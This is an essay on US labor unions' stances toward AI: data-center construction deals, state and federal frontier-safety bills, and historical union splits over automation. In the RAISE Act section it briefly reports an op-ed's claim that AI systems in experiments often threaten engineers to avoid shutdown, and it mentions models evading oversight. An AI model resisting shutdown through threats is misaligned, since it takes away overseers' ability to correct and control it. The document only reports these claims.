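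Several unions opposed the bill, including at least two AFL-CIO affiliates. Johnson (2026), who runs a climate advocacy site, reprints the flight attendants' letter to the House in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA*. Nelson signed the letter with "AFL-CIO" after the union's name. Johnson reports that National Nurses United, the National Education Association and several public employees' unions also opposed the bill.

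The flight attendants and the dockworkers (ILWU) accepted that permits take too long. They objected mainly to residents losing their say, and the ILWU also worried about rivers and water supplies. Their members share these interests with everyone else, so at least two unions lobbied on a buildout rule for reasons other than their members' jobs. Nelson wanted the next Congress to write a stronger bill, with federal minimum standards for jobs and the environment and open negotiation with each community.

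Public employees had a more familiar reason. Johnson, who opposes the law, warns that it threatens tens of thousands of federal workers. If that figure is even roughly right, public employees also had jobs at stake, but the habit of deference didn't help them. The construction unions had the president and most Republicans on their side, while federal unions were in court trying to keep their contracts.

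The building trades may have won less than the permitting reform sought in Resolution 7, which would put good union jobs first. The Boilermakers' account of the law mentions more projects and faster approvals but no wage or hiring conditions, and Nelson's letter treats federal job standards as not yet won. Faster permits also benefit non-union contractors. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the protections for electricity customers "token" in *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026).

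### Members and Microsoft

Union members have little direct say in this. They elect local and national officers, who choose or become the delegates, and the delegates vote on a text that the executive council has already approved. Arria reports that ordinary workers are pushing back against some of the leaders who embrace AI. For example, two New York teachers' union chapter leaders complained about the AFT's training academy, and some Las Vegas Teamsters wanted to slow data center construction.

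There is no good measure of how large the gap is. Gallup found that 7 in 10 Americans oppose a local data center, but it polled the general public, not union members. Millions of union members very likely agree, though construction workers probably feel differently from nurses. Members also have much of their retirement savings in the stock market, which AI companies have driven up, so a member who dislikes AI could still lose money if AI stocks crashed.

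In December 2023 the AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced a partnership to teach union leaders about AI, bring workers' views to Microsoft's developers and cooperate on policy. Microsoft also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when the federation's unions try to organize its employees. That is a concrete gain for the unions, because employers usually campaign against them.

The partnership doesn't appear to have softened the federation's criticism of tech companies. Resolution 7 accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of pushing flawed products and buying political influence. But none of the partnership's announced aims would limit what Microsoft or its partner OpenAI may build, and the talks are mostly about how AI will affect people at work. Even if Microsoft's developers listened to every suggestion from nurses and call center staff, they might improve workplace software without making a frontier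 model any safer.

### What deference favors

Deference favors unions whose members would lose work soon and know it. Suppose a national halt to construction would put 10,000 builders out of work, but would also reduce the chance that each of 500,000 office workers loses a job to AI from 10% to 8%. On average, the halt would save 10,000 office jobs, as many as the builders would lose. But the builders know who they are, and their locals can bring them to a hearing. No office worker could tell that the halt had saved their job, and most wouldn't have a union, so the AFL-CIO would hear from the builders and from very few of the office workers.

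The AFL-CIO also favors rules on how people use AI over rules on what companies build. SMART faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since it represents both sheet metal workers who build data centers and railroad workers who worry about automation. It handles this by objecting to AI that employers use for surveillance or exploitation, and to data centers that low-wage contractors build with public money. The AFL-CIO takes much the same position, which is a sensible way to keep both groups in one union. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers is dangerous even if union electricians built the data center and every employer uses the model considerately.

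Deference doesn't settle the AFL-CIO's position on most frontier safety rules. Few members' jobs depend on these rules, so no union has a special claim to lead or much reason to block one. An affiliate that cared enough could probably get the AFL-CIO to support incident reporting without a fight, and the AFT is the most likely to try. But the building trades could again ask the other unions to defer to them on a pause in training larger models.

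## What unions have done in fights over frontier safety laws

Several unions have supported state bills on frontier safety, even though the AFL-CIO has no policy on how companies should test their models. The best evidence comes from California, where legislative staff list each bill's supporters and opponents in their analyses. Anyone can compare those lists with campaigners' claims about their union allies.

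### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write a safety plan before training, include a way to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed it in August 2024, by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

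The official lists of SB 1047's supporters disagree. In April 2024 the only union listed was the California ironworkers' council, according to the analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). In June, a committee of the California Assembly listed the state council of the Service Employees (SEIU) but not the ironworkers. In October the ironworkers were again the only union listed, among 43 supporters. These changes don't necessarily mean that either union changed its mind. The October list also names the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce as both a supporter and an opponent, so a missing name is weak evidence that a union didn't support the bill.

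The bill's sponsors claimed more union support than any of these lists show. Their press release, quoted in the forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, names SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the ironworkers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which represents grocery workers. Campaigners have a reason to overstate their support, but at least one of the extra names is right, because SAG-AFTRA sent Newsom a letter asking him to sign, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

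No union opposed the bill on any of the three lists. The October list has more than 100 opponents, mostly start-ups and business associations.

The unions don't seem to have worked very hard for SB 1047, though. In Sacramento, a bill's sponsor usually helps write it and lobbies for it until the governor decides. The sponsors of SB 1047 were two AI safety groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, and an economic policy group. SAG-AFTRA was also trying to pass two bills on digital replicas that summer, and called them "a legislative priority" in a statement on the day one of them passed. Newsom signed both in September, twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047.

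The ironworkers are the most surprising supporters because their members build data centers. SB 1047 was also tougher when they first backed it. Until the June amendments, it would have stopped a developer from even starting to train a model that still posed an unreasonable risk, which could have reduced orders for data centers if regulators applied the rule often. But the ironworkers first backed the bill two years before the construction unions' deals with OpenAI and the other companies, and the California council may have given little thought to how it would affect building work. Unions also register positions on many bills, sometimes to help a friendly legislator, and the lists don't include their reasons.

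In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings or for critical decisions. Unions make a similar argument when they ask for rules on hospital software and automated firing. They had no reason to welcome the veto, but most could accept the approach to AI law behind it.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

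SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires a published safety report on each new model as well as a risk plan. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, and the law has no board or shutdown requirement, unlike SB 1047. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

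Three of the 48 supporters listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) are labor organizations: the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and the ironworkers. The federation's support matters most because it represents unions across the state, including construction locals. All eight listed opponents are business groups. But again no union sponsored the bill. Its sponsors were Encode (formerly Encode Justice), the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The federation did sponsor a separate bill to limit automated firing.

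SB 53 was also easy for unions to support. It followed the advice of experts whom Newsom had appointed after the earlier veto. It passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly 45 to 7, so a union that backed it was unlikely to anger any legislator whose help it needed.

Only the whistleblower protections in these bills dealt with people at work. SB 1047 would have covered a developer's own employees and those of its contractors. An earlier draft of SB 53 protected employees in general, but shortly before the final vote legislators narrowed the protections, mainly to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A union that cared mainly about workers' rights inside AI companies had good reason to complain. All three labor organizations were still on the list on September 9, four days after the last amendments, though staff may not have had time to record a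 change.

No union is on record as acting on the whistleblower sections alone. A group can register partial support, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation did on SB 1047 in June 2024 under the heading "Support If Amended". No union used that heading or the one for conditional opposition, which suggests the unions were content with the bills as a whole or weren't interested enough to ask for changes.

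New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to describe their safety plans in detail and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, repeat violations can cost a developer $3 million, and fees on developers pay for a new state office to enforce the law.

The clearest union support for RAISE came from Wayne Spence, the president of the Public Employees Federation, which represents professional and technical staff in New York's state government. Spence wrote a newspaper article with Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, a month before Governor Hochul signed the bill. In Bores and Spence (2025), *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, they warned that leading models can help people make biological weapons, and that in experiments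 AI systems often threaten engineers to avoid being shut down. They compared the bill to asbestos inspections and building codes, which "don't stop construction", and didn't mention job losses.

The article matters because Spence could easily have argued from members' jobs and chose catastrophic risk instead, though a union gives up very little by publishing an article like this, and Bores had every reason to look for a co-author from labor. The union also put the argument in front of its members a week later by reprinting the article in its own magazine as Spence and Bores (2025).

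| Union | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California ironworkers | On the April and October lists of supporters | On the list of supporters | Not applicable |
| SEIU California | On the June list; named by sponsors | On the list | Not applicable |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Named by sponsors | On the list | Not applicable |
| SAG-AFTRA | Letter to the governor; named by sponsors | Not on the list | No known position |
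| UFCW | Named by sponsors | Not on the list | No known position |
| Public Employees Federation (New York) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Article by its president |

The Teamsters, the nurses' and teachers' unions and the other construction unions do not appear on any of the California lists. Some of them belong to the state federation and may have let it speak for them on SB 53.

### The 2025 attempt to freeze state AI laws

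In June 2025 Republican senators tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by putting a freeze, tied to federal broadband money, in that year's tax and spending bill. The AFL-CIO and 29 other labor organizations asked the Senate to remove the freeze, according to *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*, published by the AFL-CIO's transportation department (TTD). The New York City labor council (NYC CLC) published a version with the same title that lists 32 organizations besides the AFL-CIO, so a few unions may have signed late.

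The unions' objections were mostly about employers and consumers, and included surveillance of workers, firing by algorithm, manipulation of prices and wages, and deepfakes. The closest they came to mentioning frontier safety was a phrase about "dangerous experimentation with AI-enabled automation systems". The freeze would also have blocked RAISE, which the New York legislature passed that month, and SB 53, which was still in the California legislature. The unions mentioned neither bill when they announced the letter.

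Five of NABTU's 14 unions signed: the electricians, boilermakers, elevator constructors, painters and sheet metal workers. NABTU itself, the plumbers and the national ironworkers' union did not. The electricians' signature is the most interesting, since they expected to gain as much from data centers as anyone. A freeze on state laws offered them nothing at that point, because the main threat to their jobs was local refusals to allow data centers, which they could oppose directly.

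The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general had also objected to it, so the unions can claim only part of the credit. Their opposition is also poor evidence of what they think about frontier models, because the freeze covered nearly every kind of AI law, and any union with a workplace bill in a state legislature had reason to fight it.

### The Great American AI Act

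A federal proposal a year later separated these interests. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would leave state laws on how people use AI in place.

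In return, Congress would regulate frontier developers itself. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they judge and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Trahan's office also promised federal standards for audits and whistleblowers, which state attorneys general could still enforce. Fines could reach $1 million a day, so a company that failed to publish its plan for 30 days could owe $30 million. Under SB 53, it could owe $1 million if a court counted the failure as one violation.

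The draft would have affected the state laws that unions care about very differently:

| State law | Who in labor has most at stake | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | No union in particular | Federal rules would take their place |
| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Writers, actors and musicians | Overridden |
| Part of California's SB 942, on marking AI-made content | Actors and journalists | Overridden |
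| Limits on replacing staff or automating decisions at work, such as New York's for public employees | Public employees, drivers, nurses, office workers | Would survive, as rules on use |

A union that cared only about its members' workplaces could have accepted the draft, but the choice would have been harder for one that cared about frontier oversight. The draft offered audits and bigger fines than California's law, but it would have stopped states from going further for three years.

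AI safety groups were among the first to object to the override. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the override. Critics also argued that the override would reach further than its sponsors said. That worry is reasonable, because the line between developing and using a model is unclear. For example, if a state required chatbots to avoid simulating friendship with children, as the AFT wants, a company might have to train its model differently and could then argue that the state was regulating development.

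It is unclear how hard any union fought this draft. The best evidence is a letter from that spring asking Congress to make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. The AFL-CIO signed it, as did seven unions: the AFT, AFSCME, SEIU, the Communications Workers, the UFCW, California's school employees and the western branch of the Writers Guild. Given that position, all of them would be expected to oppose the draft. No construction union signed, though five had in 2025. But the nurses and the auto workers, who have no deals with data center companies, also signed in 2025 and not in 2026, so the construction unions' absence may mean little.

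I doubt that unions would hold to this standard if Congress offered them enough. The AFL-CIO and SAG-AFTRA already accept a limited override of state law in the NO FAKES Act, in return for a federal right for performers. A better test would be a bill that protected every American worker from automated firing, but only if states gave up their frontier safety laws. I expect most unions would take that deal, perhaps after asking for better terms. They have sponsored workplace bills and fought for them for several years, but mostly just endorsed SB 1047 and SB 53. If Congress offered strict audits of frontier developers in exchange for overriding states' workplace laws, unions would almost certainly refuse.

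Unions also have practical reasons to keep power in the states. Union federations in California and New York can get bills passed that would fail in a Republican Congress. If state legislatures can regulate AI developers, unions can ask them for other measures later. Opposing preemption is therefore useful to unions whatever they think of the risks from frontier models.

### Alliances with AI safety groups

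The unions' spring 2026 letter is the best example of labor and safety groups working together. The Economic Policy Institute organized it with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed it. The Future of Life Institute, known for its 2023 call to pause the training of the largest models, signed on May 7, after the letter had been delivered.

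The unions got most of what they wanted in the letter. It asks Congress to put workers at the center of any federal AI law and urges a new House Democratic commission on AI to listen to members with expertise in labor protections. It doesn't ask for testing, incident reports or limits on training. It argues against preemption partly on the grounds that rigid federal rules would fail to keep up with changing AI risks, an argument safety groups also make. Those groups got a place in a coalition with SEIU, AFSCME and the AFL-CIO at a time when the industry was spending heavily to get state laws overridden.

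Encode sponsored SB 53, and California's union federation supported the bill. Each side has now publicly supported the other's cause, though neither seems to have put much money or staff time into it. That is a normal way for an alliance to begin. The next step would be for a union to have a lobbyist work on a safety bill, or for a safety group to spend money on a workplace bill that does nothing about frontier models.

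The alliance could also break. Steinhauser objected to the Great American AI Act on the grounds that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". A safety group that thinks this way might accept an override of state laws if Congress wrote strong enough rules for frontier developers. Unions might accept one in return for strong workplace rules. Companies that want a single national law therefore have a reason to offer either side a bill that the other would oppose.

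AFT president Randi Weingarten moved closer to the safety groups' own concerns when she appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026. Critics of AI on the right gained an ally with a large membership and close ties to Democrats, and Weingarten reached an audience well beyond the usual supporters of a teachers' union. Appearing there didn't commit the AFT to anything, and it probably didn't cause her December call for a pause, which grew out of older worries.

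### Unions in Britain and the European Union

Unions in Europe have also concentrated on the workplace. In 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's main union federation, published a draft AI bill that would make employers consult workers about high-risk AI and give people a right to human review of important decisions. The bill isn't aimed at how companies train frontier models. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has campaigned mainly for a separate EU law on management by algorithm. The EU's AI Act sets common duties for developers of general-purpose models but lets national governments and union contracts protect workers more strongly than it does. It roughly combines the Great American AI Act's approach to developers with the minimum standard that American unions want for workers. European unions therefore haven't had to choose between frontier oversight and their own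 workplace laws, which may be one reason they have spent less effort on rules for general-purpose models than on rules for employers.

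## Earlier technologies that split the unions

Unions fought over new technology long before AI. Containers divided dockworkers, remote controls set two railroad unions against each other, and computers eliminated the newspaper printers' trade. The Keystone XL oil pipeline split the AFL-CIO much as data centers have. Enough time has passed to see who gained from the settlements and who didn't.

### Cargo containers

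Until the 1960s, longshoremen, who load and unload ships, moved most general cargo one sack or box at a time. Containers let warehouse workers pack goods into steel boxes that cranes could lift aboard. According to the Oakland Museum of California's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, the longshore work on a ship fell 92%, from 11,088 hours to about 850.

Shipping companies and their customers gained the most. Crane operators kept good jobs, and inland warehouse workers, many of them Teamsters, took over packing that longshoremen had done on the pier. The men who worked in ships' holds lost the most, and some ports lost nearly all their trade. San Francisco's old piers were too cramped for containers, and by the mid-1970s most of the trade had gone to Oakland and other ports.

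On the West Coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, gave up its work rules in exchange for money. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers bring in new machines and methods. The union's 2,100-pound limit on each hoisted load no longer applied where methods had changed. Gangs had customarily kept eight men in the hold, with four working while four rested. The new minimum was four where machines did the lifting.

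In return, employers financed a fund with the $1.5 million they had already set aside and $5 million a year for five and a half years, or $29 million in total. The fund would top up a man's pay if machines cut his hours, but not if trade fell. It also paid $7,920 to men who retired after 25 years. Employers promised not to lay off registered men because of mechanization, but could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund if the union stopped work in breach of the deal. The agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, according to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, so the fund returned roughly 15% of the savings to workers. More than a third of the union's members voted against the agreement.

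Only fully registered "A men" could draw on the fund. The union and the employers had also created a class of partly registered "B men", who got the jobs that A men didn't want, usually the heaviest and dirtiest. According to Weir's *B Men and Automation* (1967), B men paid dues but had no vote. Their work helped finance the fund, because employers' payments depended on the tonnage that everyone moved, but neither they nor men who became full members after 1960 got anything from it.

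In 1963 the union and the employers removed 82 B men from the San Francisco docks after secret hearings. Weir was one of the 82, so his account is not neutral. But Lim, a historian who studies the case, also concludes that they lost their jobs without just cause. The men fought the union and the employers in court for seventeen years.

The A men needed the wage guarantee less than they had feared, because shipments for the Vietnam War kept the ports busy. In 1966 the union shared out unspent money from the fund, and 8,726 A longshoremen got about $1,223 each, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). A second agreement raised the retirement payment to $13,000, but the large ports of Wilmington (in Los Angeles), Portland, Seattle and Tacoma voted against it. Between 1958 and 1975 the number of ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast fell 31%, from 16,428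 to 11,401. Much of that fall came from the union and employers hiring fewer people.

The ILWU also wanted its members, not the Teamsters, to pack and unpack containers. After a strike that closed the ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, it won a tax on containers that other workers packed within 50 miles of a port. A federal judge ruled the tax illegal three months later, according to a supplement to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology*. The ILWU also postponed a planned merger with the Teamsters, reportedly because the ILWU's members opposed it. The settlement still guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18, so the junior men finally gained a benefit twelve years after the first deal.

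### Container rules and royalties on the East Coast

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, first tried to keep containers out. In 1958 its New York members refused to handle containers that non-members had packed away from the pier, and the next year containers were a major issue in a strike by some 70,000 workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1972). In later contracts the ILA's president, Teddy Gleason, won a guaranteed annual income for dockworkers, according to the Journal of Commerce's *East is West, West is East*.

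The ILA also tried to keep the packing work. A rule from the settlement of its 1968–69 strike gave ILA members the right to unpack and repack, at the pier, any container packed within 50 miles of the port by anyone but the cargo owner's employees. A shipping company that denied them this work owed $1,000 to a fund for surplus longshoremen, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *National Labor Relations Board v. ILA* (1980). The rule could make companies pay for the same work twice.

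Federal labor officials objected, but in 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that labor law allowed the ILA to bargain to preserve this work. The Federal Maritime Commission then found that shipping companies discriminated unlawfully under shipping law when they applied the rules to customers, and a court of appeals agreed in 1988. The U.S. Department of Justice (1988) defended that decision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the union's appeal, which left the ruling in place.

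The ILA's royalties have lasted much longer. Since 1960 shipping companies have paid the union's members for each ton of container cargo that ILA workers didn't pack. Under USMX's *Master Contract*, the agreement between the ILA and the port employers, four royalties now total $4.50 a ton on full container ships, with $2 going to members as extra pay and $2.50 to their health plan. Dockworkers therefore gain when container traffic grows. Hollywood writers would need a similar payment from AI licenses to share in the technology's growth.

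In October 2024 the ILA struck for three days, its first coastwide strike since 1977. It won a raise in the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 by 2029 and went back to work with automation unsettled. President-elect Trump then publicly supported the union's opposition to port automation, and the union and port employers reached a deal in January 2025. Nearly 99% of voting members approved it, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

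The union claimed "full protections against automation", which overstates what the contract does:

| Subject | What the contract says | What employers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and equipment | Banned until September 2030 | Use nearly any equipment with some human control, because "fully-automated" means "devoid of human interaction" |
| Ship-to-shore cranes | No remote operation | Improve cranes that have an operator on board |
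| Yard cranes that stack containers | At least one operator per new crane while it serves ships and trucks together | Operate them from an office, and keep present staffing on existing cranes |
| Other new technology | Agreement on staffing before use | Go to arbitration after about six months of failed talks |

Matthew Leech, head of the terminal company Ports America, told Lloyd's List that it would start introducing remote yard cranes "almost immediately" at some terminals. But the rule of one operator per crane is a real gain, because employers could assign several cranes to one worker at a semi-automated terminal in New Jersey, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. New hires also do better than B men did, since they start at $27 or $30 an hour and reach the top rate after four qualifying years.

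The ILWU gave up more control over the machines than the ILA did. It agreed to let employers automate terminals from 2008 "in return for substantial benefits", according to the Pacific Maritime Association (2025), the employers' group. The UCLA Labor Center (2023) reports that by 2023 three of the 12 terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had some automation. Neither union kept as many jobs as it once had. About 24,000 people work under the ILA's contract today, roughly a third of the number who struck in 1959.

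### Remote-controlled locomotives

Railroads sort freight cars in switching yards. An engineer used to drive the locomotive from the cab while workers on the ground coupled the cars. With remote control, a worker on the ground drives the locomotive using a box worn on a belt.

Railroads gained because they could run a yard crew without an engineer. Engineers lost work to ground workers, most of whom belonged to the United Transportation Union (UTU), a long-standing rival of the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers (BLE).

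The UTU accepted the work. The BLE said that its contracts required an engineer on every locomotive that moved cars, and it threatened to strike. But it had sent the railroads formal notices asking them to negotiate rules for remote control. According to the BLE, the railroads argued in court that these notices showed the union didn't already have an exclusive right to the work. In January 2002 a federal judge in Chicago barred the BLE from striking. The case is an awkward precedent for any union that asks to bargain over AI, because an employer may later treat the request as an admission that the contract doesn't already protect the work.

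In June 2002 the two unions and six railroads agreed to let an arbitration panel decide. While they waited, BLE members reported remote operators driving from inside the cab, often in the engineer's old seat. In October the railroads agreed to tell the operators to stop doing this until the panel ruled.

The neutral arbitrator, Gil Vernon, ruled against the engineers on January 10, 2003. He found no national rule that "specifically reserves remote-control operations" to them, or that bars a railroad from using technology to eliminate engineers' jobs, Progressive Railroading reported. The vote was 3 to 1, and the UTU's president voted with the railroads.

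The UTU may not have gained many jobs. According to the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers (BLE), its president, Don Hahs, predicted on the day of the ruling that 4,000 to 5,000 UTU members could lose their jobs to remote control. Hahs had just lost and had reason to exaggerate, but the logic is sound, because a railroad needs fewer people in each yard if ground workers can also drive the locomotives, whichever union represents them.

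The dispute also ended any prospect of the two unions merging soon. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers published Hahs's accusation that the UTU was trying to "grab jobs and force the merger". The engineers joined the Teamsters in 2004, and the UTU later merged with the sheet metal workers to form SMART. More than twenty years later, engineers and ground crews still mostly belong to different unions, though the unions have often worked together on crew safety.

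### Newspaper typesetting

Newspapers once employed hundreds of printers to turn reporters' copy into metal type. The Linotype machine, invented in the 1880s, made this work much faster but also let newspapers print more pages, so the number of jobs grew, according to APWU (2003), the postal workers' union. This was the scale effect. But computers could set type from a keyboard with hardly any of the printers' skill, and readers didn't buy enough extra newspapers to make up for the lost work.

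Publishers gained lower costs. Reporters and editors, many of them in the Newspaper Guild, gained more financially secure employers and eventually did much of the typing that produced the page. The printers, who belonged to the International Typographical Union, lost their craft. Their union's New York local, known as "Big Six", had the power to stop the city's newspapers.

The printers had long protected jobs with rules that made extra work. Under one rule, called "bogus", newspapers had to pay printers to set type for copy that had arrived ready to print, and the printers then melted the type down (*Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*, 2019). In the winter of 1962–63 the local struck for 114 days. According to Sherman's *The Long Goodbye* (2012), the strike shut down seven newspapers and helped close four of them for good.

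The Guild's members had reason to resent this. TIME's *Unions* explained that if a newspaper closed, printers could find work in commercial print shops, but journalists had far fewer places to go. TIME also reported that the local's president, Bertram Powers, had demanded half the wage savings from a typesetting computer at the *New York Post*. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the computer instead. The longshoremen had settled for, and received, a much smaller share of their employers' savings.

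Big Six lost its strongest source of leverage in May 1974, when it struck the *Daily News* and the newspaper showed that it could print two million copies a day without printers. In July the local reached a deal with the *Daily News* and *The New York Times*. The deal let the publishers automate typesetting and guaranteed jobs for 1,785 printers and regular substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*, according to *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 to 41, TIME's *The Press* reported.

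The guarantees let printers who already had jobs finish their careers, but publishers did not have to replace those who retired, so the craft ended with that generation. The *Times* produced its last issue with Linotype machines on July 2, 1978.

Newspaper printers in London tried to keep control of the machines. In 1986 the publisher Rupert Murdoch moved four newspapers to a new plant at Wapping, dismissed more than 5,000 striking workers and ran the plant with people recruited through the electricians' union. New York's printers had settled twelve years earlier. They settled late, when they had little power left, but still did far better than the London printers.

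The printers' union and the Guild stopped fighting and are now both part of the Communications Workers (CWA), which the typographers joined in the 1980s and the Guild in the 1990s. The CWA was still negotiating for 130 typesetters in Detroit during the newspaper strike that began there in 1995. The Guild, now the NewsGuild, is bargaining for limits on software that can write news stories.

### The Keystone XL pipeline

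Keystone XL would have carried 830,000 barrels of oil a day from Alberta to Nebraska, where it would have joined pipelines running toward Gulf Coast refineries. Like a data center, it would have given construction workers short-term jobs and produced something that other people objected to.

In 2010 TransCanada, the developer of the Keystone XL oil pipeline, signed a project labor agreement with the Laborers, Teamsters, Operating Engineers and the plumbers' and pipefitters' union. The company claimed the project would create 20,000 jobs. The State Department's 2014 review estimated that construction would directly employ about 3,900 people for one year, and that running the pipeline would take about 50 workers. Landowners and Native American tribes on the route faced the risk of spills.

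In August 2011 the Amalgamated Transit Union and the Transport Workers Union, which represent bus and subway workers, asked the State Department to refuse a permit for the Keystone XL pipeline. They worried about spills and climate change, and wanted public money to create jobs in transit and clean energy instead. A shift away from oil might have brought more passengers to public transit, but the pipeline didn't threaten any bus driver's job. National Nurses United later opposed the pipeline too.

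President Obama turned down the first application in January 2012. The Laborers then left the BlueGreen Alliance, which brings together unions and environmental groups. The Alliance had taken no position on the pipeline, but some of its members had praised Obama's decision. The Laborers' president, Terry O'Sullivan, was particularly angry at unions that had sided with the Sierra Club, a large environmental group.

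The AFL-CIO looked for wording that both sides could accept. In February 2013 its executive council called for more pipelines but didn't name Keystone XL. Sean McGarvey, who already led the construction unions, treated this as support for the project, while opponents could point out that the federation had never endorsed it. In 2016 the AFL-CIO moved closer to the construction unions by openly backing a different pipeline, Dakota Access, over objections from several affiliates.

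Presidential decisions, not an agreement among the unions, ended Keystone XL. Obama rejected the pipeline again in 2015, and Trump revived it in 2017. Biden, whom the Laborers had endorsed, canceled its permit on his first day in office in 2021, and the developer abandoned the project that June.

### How far the pipeline resembles data centers

The two disputes look alike in many ways, but the differences probably make the data center dispute harder to settle.

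| Point of comparison | Keystone XL | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Construction jobs | About 3,900 for one year | Thousands at each large site, and at least half of one Washington-area local's hours |
| Permanent jobs | About 50 | 450 at OpenAI's Michigan site, 100 at a Meta project |
| Labor agreement | One, with four unions | One at the Michigan site, looser deals with most companies |
| What opposing unions feared | Spills and climate change | The same sort of local harm, and AI replacing their members |
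| Who decides | The president, because the pipeline crossed a border | Councils, governors, legislatures and voters, site by site |
| Federation's compromise | More pipelines, without naming Keystone XL | Union-built data centers, without mentioning a moratorium |

Supporters of both kinds of project have also argued that a ban would achieve little. The State Department's review concluded that oil companies would probably move most of the oil in other ways, such as by rail. Mark McManus of the plumbers' union says much the same about data centers.

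The Keystone XL dispute differs from the AI dispute in whose jobs are at stake. Transit workers could lose the argument over the pipeline and still have jobs, but office workers who think AI will do their work are defending their paychecks, just as electricians are. The AFL-CIO's habit of deferring to the unions whose members' jobs are at stake therefore can't settle the dispute over AI.

The Keystone XL comparison also fails on scale. Keystone XL was a single project, so one signature in Washington could end the fight. Companies propose new data centers every month, and a union that loses in one state can try again in the next. This makes the dispute harder to end but easier to compromise on. Keystone's opponents wanted no pipeline, while a state can let a data center go ahead if it pays for its own power and hires union workers. The builders and the Las Vegas Teamsters have already found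 compromises like this.

AI companies also need a longer relationship with the construction unions than TransCanada did. A pipeline developer needs union support only until the pipeline is finished, but OpenAI expects to be building for years. It therefore has a reason to pay for training and lobby alongside the unions, and the unions have more to lose if they fall out with it.

### Who got paid and who was missing

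Unions got money or job guarantees when employers needed their cooperation. Longshoremen could close the ports, so employers paid for the right to change the work. New York's printers could no longer stop the *Daily News* in 1974, but the publishers still wanted a peaceful changeover, so they guaranteed the printers' jobs. The engineers got nothing because another union was willing to take their work.

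| Case | Who gained from the bargain | Who had little or no say | What happened to the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast containers | Senior, fully registered men | B men, casual workers and future recruits | B men got half the pay guarantee in 1972, and the merger with the Teamsters failed |
| East Coast containers | ILA members, through royalties | Inland packers and their employers | Courts ended most of the packing rules, and the royalties continue |
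| Remote-controlled locomotives | Railroads and some UTU members | Future yard workers | The unions stayed apart |
| Newspaper typesetting | 1,785 printers | Anyone who wanted to become a printer | Both unions joined the CWA after the craft had collapsed |
| Keystone XL | Nobody for long, because the project died | Landowners and tribes on the route | The project ended before the unions agreed |

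On the docks and in New York's composing rooms, current members voted on terms that mostly affected people who hadn't been hired yet. The same is likely with AI. A union that wins a no-layoff clause for today's claims clerks makes roughly the same bargain as Big Six, the New York printers' union. A clause that ties payments to the employer's use of AI would be closer to the container royalties won by the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which still go to dockworkers hired decades after the first containers arrived but don't help people who never get hired.

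The unions in these cases seldom settled their differences by persuading each other. Courts and arbitrators decided some disputes, a president ended one, and the printers and journalists made peace when there were few printers left. The data center dispute probably won't end in any of those ways soon. Companies still want to build data centers, no single official can stop them, and the office workers whose jobs are at risk are still in the workforce. Construction unions and office unions will probably have to keep making separate deals, state by state, while they disagree about the technology itself.

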